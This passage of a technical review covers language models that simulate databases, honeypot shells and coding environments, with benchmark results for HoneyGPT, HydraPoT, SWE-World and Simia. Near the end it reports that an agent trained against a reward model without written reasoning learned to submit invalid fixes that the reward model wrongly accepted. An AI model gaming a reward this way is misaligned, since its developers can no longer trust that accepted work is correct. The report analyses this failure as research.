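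Thinking mode did little to improve most models' Config Match on operations that change something. DeepSeek's score rose from 10% to 19%, but no other model gained more than about 2.4 percentage points. Reasoning can't predict what the clock will show, but even allowing for that, these scores could have risen much further. Some models' replies improved more, with Feedback Match rising from 12% to 61% for Claude and from 73% to 86% for Gemini. None of the seven models is among the newest, so these scores don't show how well a current one would do.

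### Training a small model for the task

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on 6,230 examples of operations, none from the benchmark's 167 environments. The trained model reached a Config Match of 45.3% over all operations, against 42.3% for the best of the seven large models without thinking mode. This is impressive for its size, but the lead is only 12 operations out of 400 and may be due to chance. With thinking mode, the best large model scored 43.5%.

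The small model is clearly better than the large models only on simple operations. It correctly predicted 80% of operations that make one change, while no large model got more than 72%. On operations that make five or more changes, it got about 7% right, a lower score than five of the seven large models.

A version trained only on operations that change records scored 47.5% on Config Match, higher than the 45.3% that the paper calls its best result. But it got none of the replies right when an operation failed or changed nothing. If it were simulating a database, it might leave the table unchanged when an insert has a duplicate key, yet still report that it had added the row.

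It is unclear whether models learn more from examples that explain how the code produces each change. In one comparison with about 5,000 examples, adding such explanations lowered Config Match from 35.0% to 30.3%, but Config Match rose slightly with a training method that adjusts fewer parameters. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites a more encouraging result from Meta's Code World Model project, where training on records of running Python programs raised an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy at predicting the output of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%. That task is easier in one important way, because it involves only a function's result and no stored records.

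The researchers also used the small model in EnvScaler, in place of the larger models that normally help to build new environments. EnvScaler keeps only environments that pass a quality check, and the number that passed rose from 191 to 204 (6.8%). The researchers call this validation circular because the accepted environments resemble the small model's training data, so the model may favour environments like those it trained on. For an independent test, people could inspect the additional environments, or train agents in them and then measure how well the agents perform on real systems.

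### Predicting the result of a query

A model simulating a database must also answer questions about its records without running a query. Most database benchmarks for language models instead test whether a model can write an SQL query, by running the query and checking what it returns.

*MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for MongoDB, a database that stores documents with named fields instead of rows in tables. The model gets a collection averaging eight documents and a search condition, and must list exactly the documents that match. A real MongoDB server supplied the correct answers. Each of the 300 problems combines three or four rules that people easily get wrong, so the scores are probably lower than they would be for typical queries.

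One of these rules concerns null, the marker for a missing value. Suppose the field `f` is 5 in the first document, null in the second and absent from the third. In MongoDB, a search for `f` greater than null finds nothing, but a model that takes the condition to mean "not null" will return the first document. In SQL, `f > NULL` also finds nothing. But a search for `f` equal to null finds the second and third documents in MongoDB, while `f = NULL` finds no rows in SQL. A model that simulates one database correctly can therefore get another one wrong.

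Chen and colleagues tested four models, all using some reasoning, and tried several ways of helping them. The table gives the percentage of problems with a completely correct answer.

| Model | No help | With a list of the rules | Able to run searches on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.1 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| deepseek-reasoner | 72.3 | 93.3 | 99.7 |
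| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1 | 95.3 | 92.1 |

Always answering that nothing matches would score 14%. As with Config Match, one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. For single documents, the models were right 92% to 99% of the time without help. Scores varied little with the number of documents, at least between five and 12, or with whether three or four rules were combined. The kind of rule mattered more, and comparisons with null were the hardest.

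The list of rules helped three of the models a lot, which suggests that they lacked knowledge of MongoDB. The list covered exactly the rules in the test, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice. The models on EnvSimBench already had the code for each operation and still made mistakes, so more knowledge of the rules would probably help them less.

Gemini did worse with the server than with the list because it often changed the search before running it. On about 28% of the problems, it never ran a search that passed a check for equivalence to the original. In one case it put an extra pair of quotation marks around a field's name, so the server looked for a field that didn't exist. Gemini tried several more times without correcting the mistake.

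Chen and colleagues tested only searches, but the same conditions determine which documents a command deletes or updates. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini were wrong, they mostly included documents that did not match, so a database they simulated would tend to delete too much. Opus 4.8 more often left out documents that did match, so those documents would remain after a deletion and appear again in later answers.

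## Honeypots that keep the state outside the model

Honeypot developers have tried several ways to stop a language model from losing state, and these differ in how much work they leave to the model. Cowrie's experimental language-model mode leaves all of it to the model. According to Cowrie's *Using the LLM Backend*, this mode has no file system and sends the model each new command with the last ten as history. That history is enough to answer `pwd` right after `cd /tmp`, but if an intruder creates a file and asks for it a dozen commands later, the history no longer includes the command that created it. The developers warn that replies may be inconsistent with the state of the file system.

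### A running account in the prompt

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *HoneyGPT*, had the model keep notes on the state. For the i-th command of a session, their system works like this:

(Aᵢ, Cᵢ, Fᵢ) = ChatGPT(P, S, Qᵢ, SRᵢ, Hᵢ)

Qᵢ is the new command. P contains general rules for acting as a honeypot, and S describes the simulated machine's hardware and software. Hᵢ is the history of commands and replies, and SRᵢ is the "System State Register", a list of the changes made so far. The model outputs three things together: what the terminal prints (Aᵢ), how the command changes the system (Cᵢ), and the command's impact on a scale from 0 to 4 (Fᵢ). Reading a file scores 0, creating one scores 1, and changing a password scores 4. Ordinary code then shows Aᵢ to the intruder and adds Cᵢ to the register.

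The impact scores determine what the system forgets. After every command, the code multiplies all stored scores by a factor w, which is less than 1, so that old commands gradually lose weight. When the prompt approaches the model's length limit, the code deletes the exchange with the lowest score from the history. Wang and colleagues wanted a new command to outweigh a high-impact one from three steps earlier. For a new score of 1 and an old score of 4, this requires

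1 > 4w³

so w must be below about 0.63. (The formula in the paper multiplies the newer score by w³ instead, which is probably a slip.)

The code never shortens the register, so a change of permissions stays in the prompt long after the exchange that made it has dropped out. But the register lists changes rather than the current state. If a file was created, renamed and deleted, the model still has to combine three entries to work out its current state, as in the experiments with boxes. The model also writes the entries itself, so a wrong one stays in the prompt for the rest of the session.

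This scoring works poorly for commands that only read data. When an intruder opens a file that nobody has opened before, the model invents its contents. The command would change nothing on a real machine, so it scores 0 and does not call for a register entry. That exchange is then among the first the code deletes, and a later `cat` of the same file may show different text.

To test HoneyGPT, Wang and colleagues replayed 1,489 commands from 160 recorded attacks. With GPT-4, HoneyGPT responded to 99.93% of them, compared with 96.98% for Cowrie. Error messages counted as responses, so these figures are weak evidence of consistency. In a separate assessment of whether the outputs followed the logic of an operating system, HoneyGPT did better than Cowrie and came close to a real machine. The replay didn't test the same models without the register, so it can't show how much the register helped.

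More of the attack commands succeeded on HoneyGPT than on the real machine. This helps keep an intruder busy, but some of those commands presumably should have failed. Wang and colleagues also report that the model sometimes returns normal-looking results for incorrect commands, which is direct evidence of the problem with mistyped commands described earlier.

In a three-month trial on the internet, an intruder searched the list of processes for the word "miner", to find programs that mine cryptocurrency. Cowrie showed no such process and the attack ended, while HoneyGPT invented one. But listing processes is another command that scores 0, and that score doesn't prompt the model to record the process it invented.

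### A record kept by a program

*HydraPoT* (Saengtong, Janpuangtong and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to maintain the record. The honeypot sends easy commands to Cowrie or a small local model and harder ones to a large model in the cloud. All three share a record called `SYSTEM_STATE`, because one may have to read a file that another created. The record covers the working directory, files and their contents, installed software, users, security settings such as passwords and permissions, and services. After each reply, the program extracts any changes from the command and the reply and updates the record. The next prompt to a model includes the updated record.

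Saengtong and colleagues tested this with 29 pairs of commands in which the correct reply to the second command depends on a change made by the first. They gave each system the pairs and compared its reply to the second command with the output of a real Ubuntu machine. The table shows the percentage of correct replies over three runs.

| First command | Second command | Without shared record | With shared record |
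|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | Cloud model | 17.2 | 100 |
| Cowrie | Local model | 79.3 | 100 |
| Cloud model | Local model | 14.9 | 100 |
| Local model | Cloud model | 14.9 | 100 |

The improvement is large, but without the shared record, the second system had apparently received no information about the first command. The test therefore shows that the system that answers needs information about the change, but it doesn't show that a record works better than a full transcript. If so, the 79.3% is also hard to explain, since a model without the information should rarely be right.

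Each test was also only two commands long, while the recorded attacks averaged about 20, so the tests don't show whether the extracted record stays correct after many updates. Even a perfect score on 29 pairs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The record also has the same gap as HoneyGPT's register, because the program doesn't update it after a command that only reads, so it omits the invented contents of a newly opened file.

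### File commands in code, and more knowledge for the model

SBASH doesn't use the model for simple file operations. Its code first compares each input with a list of shell commands, so a question in English never reaches the model. It then sorts the commands into three groups. Ordinary code runs native commands, such as `cd`, `mv` and `rm`, on a fake file system like Cowrie's. Commands that don't exist get the usual error, which prevents the model from correcting a typing mistake. The model answers the remaining commands.

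For these remaining commands, Neukirchen compared two ways of improving the replies. One is a system prompt that tells the model to act as a Linux server and print only the output. The other is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches manual pages and the programs' own help texts for the best match to the command and adds that text to the prompt.

The test used 81 commands and three small models. The table shows how similar the models' replies were to a real machine's, based on how many characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to make the two texts match. Identical texts score 100%.

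| Model | Neither | Retrieval only | Shell prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 1.7% | 10.5% | 17.5% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.9% | 19.0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 1.4% | 20.7% | 24.6% | 21.9% |

Retrieval helped a lot when the model had no instruction to act as a shell, because without either aid it tended to explain the command instead of printing its output. With that instruction, retrieval made two models slightly worse and one slightly better. It also raised the largest model's average delay from about 1.6 to 2.0 seconds.

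The low scores partly reflect harmless differences, such as in the free space on a disk or the output of `date`. But higher scores would not show that the replies were consistent. A manual page describes what `wc -l` does, but not how many lines the intruder has written to a file. In the notation used earlier, the documents describe the functions T and O and contain nothing about the current state s.

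Retrieved text can introduce a contradiction. In an example from Neukirchen's slides, the shell prompt shows the hostname `ubuntu01`, while the sample output for `uname -a` comes from a Debian machine called `cybo1`. A model that copies the sample too closely gives the simulated machine a second name and a different version of Linux.

The fake file system should therefore help consistency more than any other part of SBASH, but the experiment did not measure its effect. The file system also creates a new problem, because the code may delete a file and the model may then answer the next command about it. The model would need information about the deletion, but none of the published processing steps gives it the file system's current contents.

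### Stored answers

*LLMHoney* (Malhotra, 2025) combines a virtual file system with a dictionary of stored answers to common commands. The honeypot looks up each command in the dictionary and, if it finds an entry, prints the stored answer at once. Otherwise it sends the command to a language model, with information about the current state in the prompt, and prints the reply.

A stored answer can help consistency as well as speed. A model that describes the processor twice may invent two different processors, while a dictionary returns the same description each time. But a stored answer is safe only if it equals O(s, a) for every state s that the session can reach. A command that prints the processor type meets this condition, at least on a machine whose hardware doesn't change. Malhotra gives `ls` and `cat /etc/passwd` as examples of commands in the dictionary, but their stored answers become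 wrong when an intruder creates a file or adds a user, unless the code also updates the entries.

Malhotra compared 13 models on 138 Linux commands: two versions of Google's Gemini and 11 small open models. For each reply, he measured the delay and the similarity to the output of a real shell. BLEU counts short word sequences that both texts share, cosine similarity compares their words regardless of order, and Jaro-Winkler similarity compares characters. All three run from 0 to 1. A selection:

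| Model | Mean delay | BLEU | Cosine | Jaro-Winkler | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 3.2 s | 0.245 | 0.405 | 0.711 | 12.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2.1 s | 0.224 | 0.388 | 0.706 | 12.2% |
| Phi3, 3.8 billion parameters | 3.6 s | 0.061 | 0.209 | 0.611 | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 2.0 s | 0.085 | 0.235 | 0.578 | 20.9% |
| Gemma3, 1 billion | 0.5 s | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.517 | 25.9% |
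| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion | 13.1 s | 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.476 | 8.6% |

Gemini 2.0 came closest to the real outputs, but even its replies shared few word sequences with them. The test for a successful reply was much more lenient, requiring only that either cosine or Jaro-Winkler similarity be above 0.4. Every one of the 13 models had an average Jaro-Winkler similarity above 0.45. The hallucination rate is no better a guide to accuracy, since DeepSeek's rate is lower than Gemini 2.0's even though its replies have almost nothing in common with the real outputs.

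None of these figures measures consistency over a session. Malhotra reports that the models' replies agreed with the known files and users, and Bridges and colleagues describe the model in LLMHoney as state-aware. But Malhotra acknowledges testing the commands "mostly in isolation", and he did not compare LLMHoney with Cowrie. His argument that a virtual file system helps is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show how much it helps.

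### Code that holds the state, and a model that words the rest

In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) go furthest, in principle, in keeping the state outside the model. They want code to store the state and the model only to describe it. A command that changes something should update the stored state first, and the model should then write a reply that fits it.

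Cantelli-Forti and colleagues arrived at this design after a prototype failed. The prototype sent the intruder's commands to a language model in the cloud that was told to behave like an Ubuntu shell. The simulated file system became incoherent, and the model confused files with directories and printed parts of its instructions or its reasoning on the terminal. The researchers concluded that the chat history was not enough to keep the simulation consistent.

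Their full design gives each intruder *i* a separate state:

Sᵢ = (Fᵢ, Pᵢ, Nᵢ, Cᵢ, Lᵢ, Mᵢ)

- F holds files, directories and permissions.
- P holds processes and services, including tools that the intruder has planted.
- N holds what is visible over the network, such as open ports and the machine's SSH keys.
- C holds passwords and other credentials, some of them bait.
- L holds logs of the intruder's actions.
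- M holds the model's context and the facts that it has made up, such as user names and project names.

The last item addresses the gap in HoneyGPT and HydraPoT. If the system saves invented facts when the model first prints them, reading a file can add to the record, even though reading a file on a real machine changes nothing.

The system that they built and measured is simpler. It combines Cowrie with a language model on a local computer, and a command passes through these steps until one of them produces an answer:

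1. Code handles commands that are part of the shell itself, such as `cd` and `export`.
2. Code answers "command not found" for certain attack tools, unless the intruder has installed them earlier in the session.
3. Cowrie answers the commands that it implements, using its fake file system.
4. A cache returns a stored reply if it has one.
5. The model writes a reply.

The model receives a system prompt and a session history shortened to 20 messages of up to 150 characters each. The description of its inputs doesn't include the current contents of the file system. The measured system therefore keeps part of the state in code but only partly achieves the aim of having the model describe that state.

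### Cost, and quality in use

Most of the measurements concern cost. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues propose judging a honeypot by how much effort the intruder spends on it compared with what it costs the defender. So far they have measured only the defender's cost.

| Version | Tokens per session | Model calls | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial version | about 13,134 | 10 | about 3 s |
| With Cowrie's own commands | about 7,259 | 6 | about 2 s |
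| With further savings | about 4,855 | 4 | about 1.5 s |

Token use fell by about 63%. About seven tenths of that reduction came from using Cowrie to handle the commands it already supported. The rest came from measures such as the cache, a shorter system prompt and a shorter history. The shorter history may make replies less consistent, because it removes earlier commands that the model may need, but these figures don't measure that effect.

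The team also tested five open models on 44 single commands, without Cowrie. An automatic check failed replies that, for example, revealed that the system was artificial, contained chatbot formatting or looked too short, but a reply that contradicted an earlier one could still pass.

Tested alone, Gemma 4 26B-A4B passed on about 97% of the commands and Llama 3.1 8B on about 95%. Inside the honeypot, before the team's corrections, Gemma's rate fell to about 57% and Llama's rose to about 100%. One reason for such differences is that Cowrie handles the easy commands and leaves the unusual ones to the model, so a test of the model alone uses a different mix of commands from the one the model receives in the honeypot.

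The other reason is that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, which are reasoning models, sometimes printed their reasoning on the simulated terminal, in lines such as "The user wants to...". An intruder who reads this knows that a language model is answering. shelLM had prompted its older model to think in steps to improve the replies, but here only about 3% of Gemma 4's tokens were useful output, and most of the rest were visible reasoning.

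To stop the leaks, the team told the models to print only terminal output, replaced some replies with fixed text, and added a filter that deletes any line containing one of more than 30 typical phrases. With these changes, Gemma 4 reached about 100% on a set of 13 commands. But the filter can also delete genuine output. For example, one of its phrases is "note:", which the compiler `gcc` prints in many messages.

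A comparison with an ordinary copy of Cowrie used the same number of commands. Cowrie did not recognize `journalctl`, which prints the system log, or `ss`, which lists network connections, and the new system gave realistic replies to both. But one of the replies published as an improvement is wrong. Cowrie answered `cat /etc/shadow 2>/dev/null` with "No such file", and the new system answered with "permission denied". `2>/dev/null` discards error messages, so a real machine that refused access would print nothing.

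### A separate machine for each returning intruder

In the full design, an intruder who returns after a week would find his files, passwords and planted programs where he left them, and other intruders would not see them. shelLM attempts something similar by replaying the text of past sessions. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues want to restore a stored state instead, which means that the system must first decide whose state to load. It compares the new session *r* with each stored state Sᵢ and calculates a score:

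Γ(r, Sᵢ) = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + βₖφₖ

Each φ measures, from 0 to 1, how well one clue fits, and the weights β add up to 1. Clues include the network address, the password and the typical order of commands. Using a back door that only one earlier intruder planted should get more weight than coming from the same network.

Suppose the weights are 0.5 for the back door, 0.3 for the password and 0.2 for the network. Someone who returns from a new network but uses the old back door and password scores 0.8, while a stranger from the old network scores 0.2. The system loads a stored state only if its score is high enough and clearly higher than the next best. Otherwise, the visitor gets a provisional machine that shows only what doesn't conflict with the plausible stored states, and the system updates the scores as the visitor types.

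This persistent state for each intruder is only a specification so far. The team has not yet connected it to the honeypot they measured, and no experiment has measured how often it would load the wrong state. The measured honeypot does keep a log of real logins between sessions, and its uptime keeps increasing. It also saves each session's file changes, but for later analysis.

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues plan to compare a honeypot without lasting state, one with lasting state but no language model, and one with both. They point out that if the second does as well as the third at lower cost, most of the benefit comes from the state. A consistency test would need the same three versions.

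### One file in a hybrid honeypot

The following hypothetical session shows how a hybrid of this kind can fail. The code implements `echo`, `wc` and `ls`, and the model answers everything else. The directory is empty at the start. The intruder creates a file, adds a line, counts the lines, and runs `gzip`, which replaces the file with a compressed version. The option `-v` makes `gzip` report what it has done.

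| Command | Answered by | Reply | Files in the stored state afterwards | Reply of a real machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `echo alpha > list.txt` | code | (nothing) | `list.txt`, one line | (nothing) |
| `echo beta >> list.txt` | code | (nothing) | `list.txt`, two lines | (nothing) |
| `wc -l list.txt` | code | `2 list.txt` | `list.txt`, two lines | `2 list.txt` |
| `gzip -v list.txt` | model | a message that ends `replaced with list.txt.gz` | `list.txt`, two lines | a similar message |
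| `ls` | code | `list.txt` | `list.txt`, two lines | `list.txt.gz` |
| `wc -l list.txt` | code | `2 list.txt` | `list.txt`, two lines | `wc: list.txt: No such file or directory` |

The first three replies are reliable because the code works with a stored file. The model's reply to `gzip` is also correct, except perhaps for the percentage in the message. But the reply is only text and doesn't change the stored file, so the next `ls` contradicts it.

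A model that worked from the transcript alone might have got this `ls` right, since the message about the replacement is directly above it. The hybrid fails because it keeps one account of the machine in code and another in the model's replies, and never reconciles them. The cache can add another contradiction. If it stores replies by command text alone, a second `gzip -v list.txt` returns the same success message, although the file should be gone.

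The rule that the stored state must change first doesn't solve this by itself. The code can apply the rule only if it can determine what a command changes, and the commands sent to the model are the ones the code doesn't implement.

A program could instead extract the change from the model's reply, as in HydraPoT. Here the message printed with `-v` names both files, but without `-v` a successful `gzip` prints nothing, so the program would have to work out the change from the command. The new information must also reach the code that answers `ls`. Saengtong and colleagues could not test Cowrie as the reader in their pairs because their version of Cowrie could not take in changes from the shared record. In their later trial of the whole system, they gave Cowrie only reading commands that did not depend on the state and sent other simple commands to the local model.

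If the model listed every change, a checked list like the one in Trace2Env could be used to update the stored files. But on EnvSimBench, the models often left changes out. Simulators for coding agents can avoid part of the problem by actually performing file operations and predicting only what programs print.

A program that the intruder brings in is even harder to simulate, because the code and the model may both be unable to predict its effects. The honeypot could report that the file has the wrong format for this machine and leave the stored state unchanged. Later replies would then be consistent with the error message, but the intruder would probably give up or try another program.

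## SWE-World: real file operations with predicted program output

A coding agent that fixes bugs reads a project's files, edits them, runs the program or its tests, and uses the output to decide what to do next. To run the code, it needs a working copy of the project with the right version of every library. Developers usually package this in a Docker container, and each project needs its own container because projects depend on different libraries.

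Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe the work this takes in *Dockerless*. Someone has to build the container, resolve conflicts between libraries, find the relevant tests, and write scripts that run them and read the results. Automated tools succeed with only a limited share of projects, and many private or old ones have no reproducible setup. Training may involve thousands of tasks, so the containers can also take up a lot of storage. *SWE-MiniSandbox* reduces storage by avoiding a separate container for each task, but it still executes the code, so it can't help with a project that nobody can get to run.

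*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, February 2026) replaces running code with predictions. It divides the work much as the hybrid honeypots do. A light sandbox stores the project's files and carries out commands that list, search, read or edit them, such as `ls`, `grep` and `cat`. When the agent tries to run code, a language model called the transition model predicts the printed output, any error messages and the exit code (0 if the program succeeded). When the agent submits its fix, another language model, the reward model, predicts a test report and gives a verdict of 1 if it predicts that all the required tests would pass, or 0 otherwise.

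In the notation used earlier, the sandbox computes both s′ = T(s, a) and o = O(s, a) for a file command. For a program, the transition model predicts only the output ô, and the stored files stay as they were:

s′ = s

Sun and colleagues don't have the model simulate file operations because it might invent files and badly mislead the agent, and because real file operations require almost no resources.

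For each run, the transition model gets a description of the bug, all the agent's edits so far, the command, and the code that the command runs, instead of the transcript. It therefore can't lose an edit in a long history, and its earlier mistakes don't enter its next prompt. It also gets the project developers' correct fix and a short analysis of the bug, neither of which the agent ever sees. Another language model, GLM-4.6, wrote the analysis using the fix and the tests. Because it needs the correct fix, SWE-World can simulate only bugs that someone has already fixed.

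### One bug fix, step by step

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Django's login function queried the database even when the caller gave no user name. The developers added two lines that stop the function early if the user name or the password is missing.

The table shows a hypothetical agent working on this bug in SWE-World. The agent writes a script, `check.py`, that creates a small database in the file `check.db`, calls the login function without a user name, and prints how many queries the call made.

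| | Action | Handled by | Result | Stored or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search for the login function | sandbox | its file and line number | stored |
| 2 | read that file | sandbox | the current text | stored |
| 3 | create `check.py` | sandbox | a new file | stored |
| 4 | `python check.py` | transition model | `queries: 1` | guessed |
| 5 | add the two lines | sandbox | a changed file | stored |
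| 6 | `python check.py` | transition model | `queries: 0` | guessed |
| 7 | `ls` | sandbox | `check.py`, but no `check.db` | stored, but a real machine would list both |
| 8 | submit the fix | reward model | a test report and the verdict 1 | guessed from the stored edits |

The prediction changes from 1 to 0 because the new edit is in the transition model's prompt. An agent that checked only for a missing user name would get the same two numbers. If the project's tests also cover a missing password, the reward model must detect that this case is still broken and predict a failure.

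### How accurate the predictors are

Training the predictors required Docker containers. Sun and colleagues ran agents based on GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 in them on three public collections of tasks, and recorded each program's output and the final test results. They used both failed and successful attempts, and balanced the reward model's examples so that half ended in failure. They fine-tuned 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on about 26,000 examples for the transition model and 21,000 for the reward model.

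SWE-World also tried adding written reasoning to the examples. A larger model received the real result and wrote reasoning that led to it, as if it hadn't seen that result. This hardly helped the transition model, but in a comparison with 4,000 examples it raised the reward model's accuracy from 58% to 71%.

Sun and colleagues tested the transition model by running an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. They varied only the source of the program output and ran the real tests on the final fixes.

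| Source of program output | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Real containers | 68.4% |
| Transition model, 72 billion parameters | 60.2% |
| GLM-4.7, prompted but not trained for this | 59.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted but not trained for this | 56.2% |
| Transition model, 32 billion parameters | 55.2% |

With the best predictor, the agent scored 8.2 percentage points lower than with real program output. The test had no control in which the agent got no program output, but Zeng and colleagues came close by putting four other models in a bare Linux system without the projects' libraries or test programs. Across three benchmarks, those agents' solve rates averaged 7.1 points lower than in full containers. The models and tools differ too much for a direct comparison, but it is unclear whether the predicted output helped MiniMax at all. Any benefit could have come partly from hints, since the transition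 model has access to the correct fix.

On attempts at SWE-bench Verified, the 72-billion-parameter reward model's verdicts agreed with the real tests 77.0% of the time, and the smaller model's agreed 75.4% of the time. The published figures imply that always answering "pass" would have been right about 55% of the time. The smaller model accepted roughly a quarter of all failing fixes, and 22% of the fixes it accepted failed the real tests.

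### What the trained agents score

Sun and colleagues again used strong models to generate training examples, this time inside SWE-World. They could include 16,550 newly collected tasks from 3,763 projects without building a container for any of them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to imitate 5,700 attempts that the reward model had accepted, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 52.0%. Reinforcement learning, in which the agent improved by trial and error using the reward model's output, raised it to 55.0%.

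Agents of the same size trained in real containers scored between 20.6% and 54.6%. Sun and colleagues say their agents significantly outperform these, but the lead over the best one is only two tasks out of 500. The agents also differ in their original models, teachers and training tasks.

A better comparison keeps those things the same. Sun and colleagues used the same teachers and prompts to collect 5,700 attempts in Docker and 5,700 in SWE-World, then fine-tuned the same model on each set. The agent trained on the Docker set scored 51.4% and the one trained on the SWE-World set scored 52.2%, a difference of four tasks that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that predicted output can be good enough for imitation learning. One reason may be that the agent learns to reproduce only the teacher's reasoning and commands. A wrong output therefore does harm only if it leads the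 teacher to take a bad step in an attempt that the reward model still accepts.

The predicted output may not have been necessary. Zeng and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter agent in the bare Linux system, without a transition model. A separate verifier, which also knows the correct fix, searched the project's files for evidence and judged each attempt. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 59.6% to 62.0%, against 62.4% for a version whose reinforcement learning used containers and real tests. The high starting score left little room for a difference, but the result was similar on a benchmark with several programming languages, where the agent rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, against 51.3% with real tests. Choosing good attempts mattered, since imitating all 16,000 collected attempts lowered the SWE-bench Verified score to 58.8%, while imitating the verifier's top 4,000 raised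 it to 60.6%.

The highest score in *SWE-World*, 68.2%, comes from letting the agent try each task eight times and submitting the attempt that the reward model rates best. But the reward model's prompt contains the correct fix and the hidden tests for those same tasks. A developer with a new bug has neither, so this score doesn't show how well the method would work in practice. The 55.0% score may have a milder form of the same problem, because the paper's description suggests that the agent got predicted output during the test too, from a transition model that had been given the fix.

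### The flaws in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026, the month *SWE-World* appeared. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark). In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

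OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the Django fix from the example above when given the task number and part of the description.

These problems least affect the comparison between the two sets of 5,700 attempts, because both agents started from the same model and faced the same tests. A flawed test can still hide a real difference if it fails both agents. Comparisons with agents built on other models are weaker, since those models may have memorized more or fewer of the answers.

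The predictors may also benefit from memorized code. Their prompt contains the script or tests being run and the two sets of edits, but not the rest of the project. If the script calls a function in another file, the transition model must predict what the function does without seeing its code, which is much easier for well-known public code like Django's. The method would be most useful for private projects and projects that nobody can run, but this benchmark can't show how accurate the predictions are for such projects.

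### Simia: invented replies from every tool

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, a system that uses no real tools. A language model makes up every tool reply. Its prompt describes the available tools and the rules, and includes an example session. In one case, an airline's service agent looks up a customer called `nina_cho_7712`, whose details are not in the prompt. The simulator takes her reservation number from the conversation and makes up her email, home address and date of birth, which are recorded only in the transcript.

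Li and colleagues used GPT-5 and o4-mini to write whole practice sessions, including the user's messages, the agent's actions and the tools' replies. On τ²-Bench, which tests customer service for an airline and a shop, fine-tuning on these sessions raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 36.9% to 58.9%, above GPT-4o's 54.2%. On AgentBench's operating system tasks, which are the most similar to terminal work, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.8% to 34.5%. Qwen3-8B scored 31.3% when trained on the much smaller set of real sessions that the invented ones were based on. When the researchers compared training on equal numbers of real and invented sessions, the results were similar on two benchmarks, and the invented sessions gave better results on τ²-Bench.

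They also tried reinforcement learning on office tasks, with o4-mini writing the replies and judging success. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen2.5-7B completed afterwards.

| Training | Tasks with two programs | Tasks with three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Plus practice with real tools | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Plus practice with invented replies | 64.7 | 34.5 |

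The percentages look like fractions of 51 and 55 tasks, so the agent trained on simulated replies solved only two or three more tasks in each column than the agent trained with real tools. Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator's error messages were more helpful. When an appointment failed, the real program gave a short fixed message, while the simulator explained that the time overlapped with a lunch break. If they are right, the agent learned more because the simulator did not behave like the real program.

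According to the paper's summary, the simulator needs no access to the real test data. But the published prompt for the office tasks has a field for that data, so this simulator probably started with a description of the files. It still had to infer later changes from the history.

Simia's results show that an agent can learn useful skills from simulations that store no files or records. They don't show that the simulations were consistent, because Li and colleagues scored the trained agents, not the simulators' replies. An agent can practise the rules for cancelling a flight with any plausible customer, even if the customer's address changes during the conversation. A coding agent, however, needs the exact text of the files, because one invented function name can make its edit useless.

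The contrast also can't show how much SWE-World gains from its sandbox, because the tasks, models and training data all differ. Testing that would require running the same coding tasks with real files and with predicted ones. For customer service, one could compare Simia with a version that stores each invented customer in a database.

### Errors that remain

Running a program in SWE-World never changes the stored files, as with `gzip` in the hybrid honeypot. For example, Django's `makemigrations` command normally writes a file that describes changes to the database. The transition model may correctly print the new file's name, but its answer has no field for changed files, so the agent can't open the file.

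The transition model can also predict the wrong output when the same program runs twice. On a real machine, a script that creates a database table without checking whether the table already exists succeeds the first time and fails the second. The transition model gets the same prompt both times, because nothing records the first run. Sun and colleagues set its temperature to 0, so it would normally predict the same success message again.

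A wrong verdict can do more damage than a wrong output, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the reward model accepts. In one run, Sun and colleagues used a reward model that gave its verdict without written reasoning. After about 20 training steps, the agent's attempts became much shorter, and it learned to submit invalid fixes that the reward model accepted as correct. Training stayed stable with a reward model that wrote out its reasoning. But that version still accepts about a quarter of failing fixes, so the agent might learn to exploit those errors too in a longer run. Developers could check for this by regularly running the real tests on some accepted fixes, at least for projects that already have a container.

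## Qwen-AgentWorld: a model trained to predict terminal output

Alibaba's Qwen team presented Qwen-AgentWorld in June 2026 as a language world model, which is a language model trained to predict what an environment returns after an action. It stores no files and predicts everything that appears on the terminal, including file contents, whereas SWE-World stores a project's files and predicts only what programs print. Most of the models tested as simulated hosts or databases were only prompted for the task, so Qwen-AgentWorld gives some idea of how much large-scale training for it helps.

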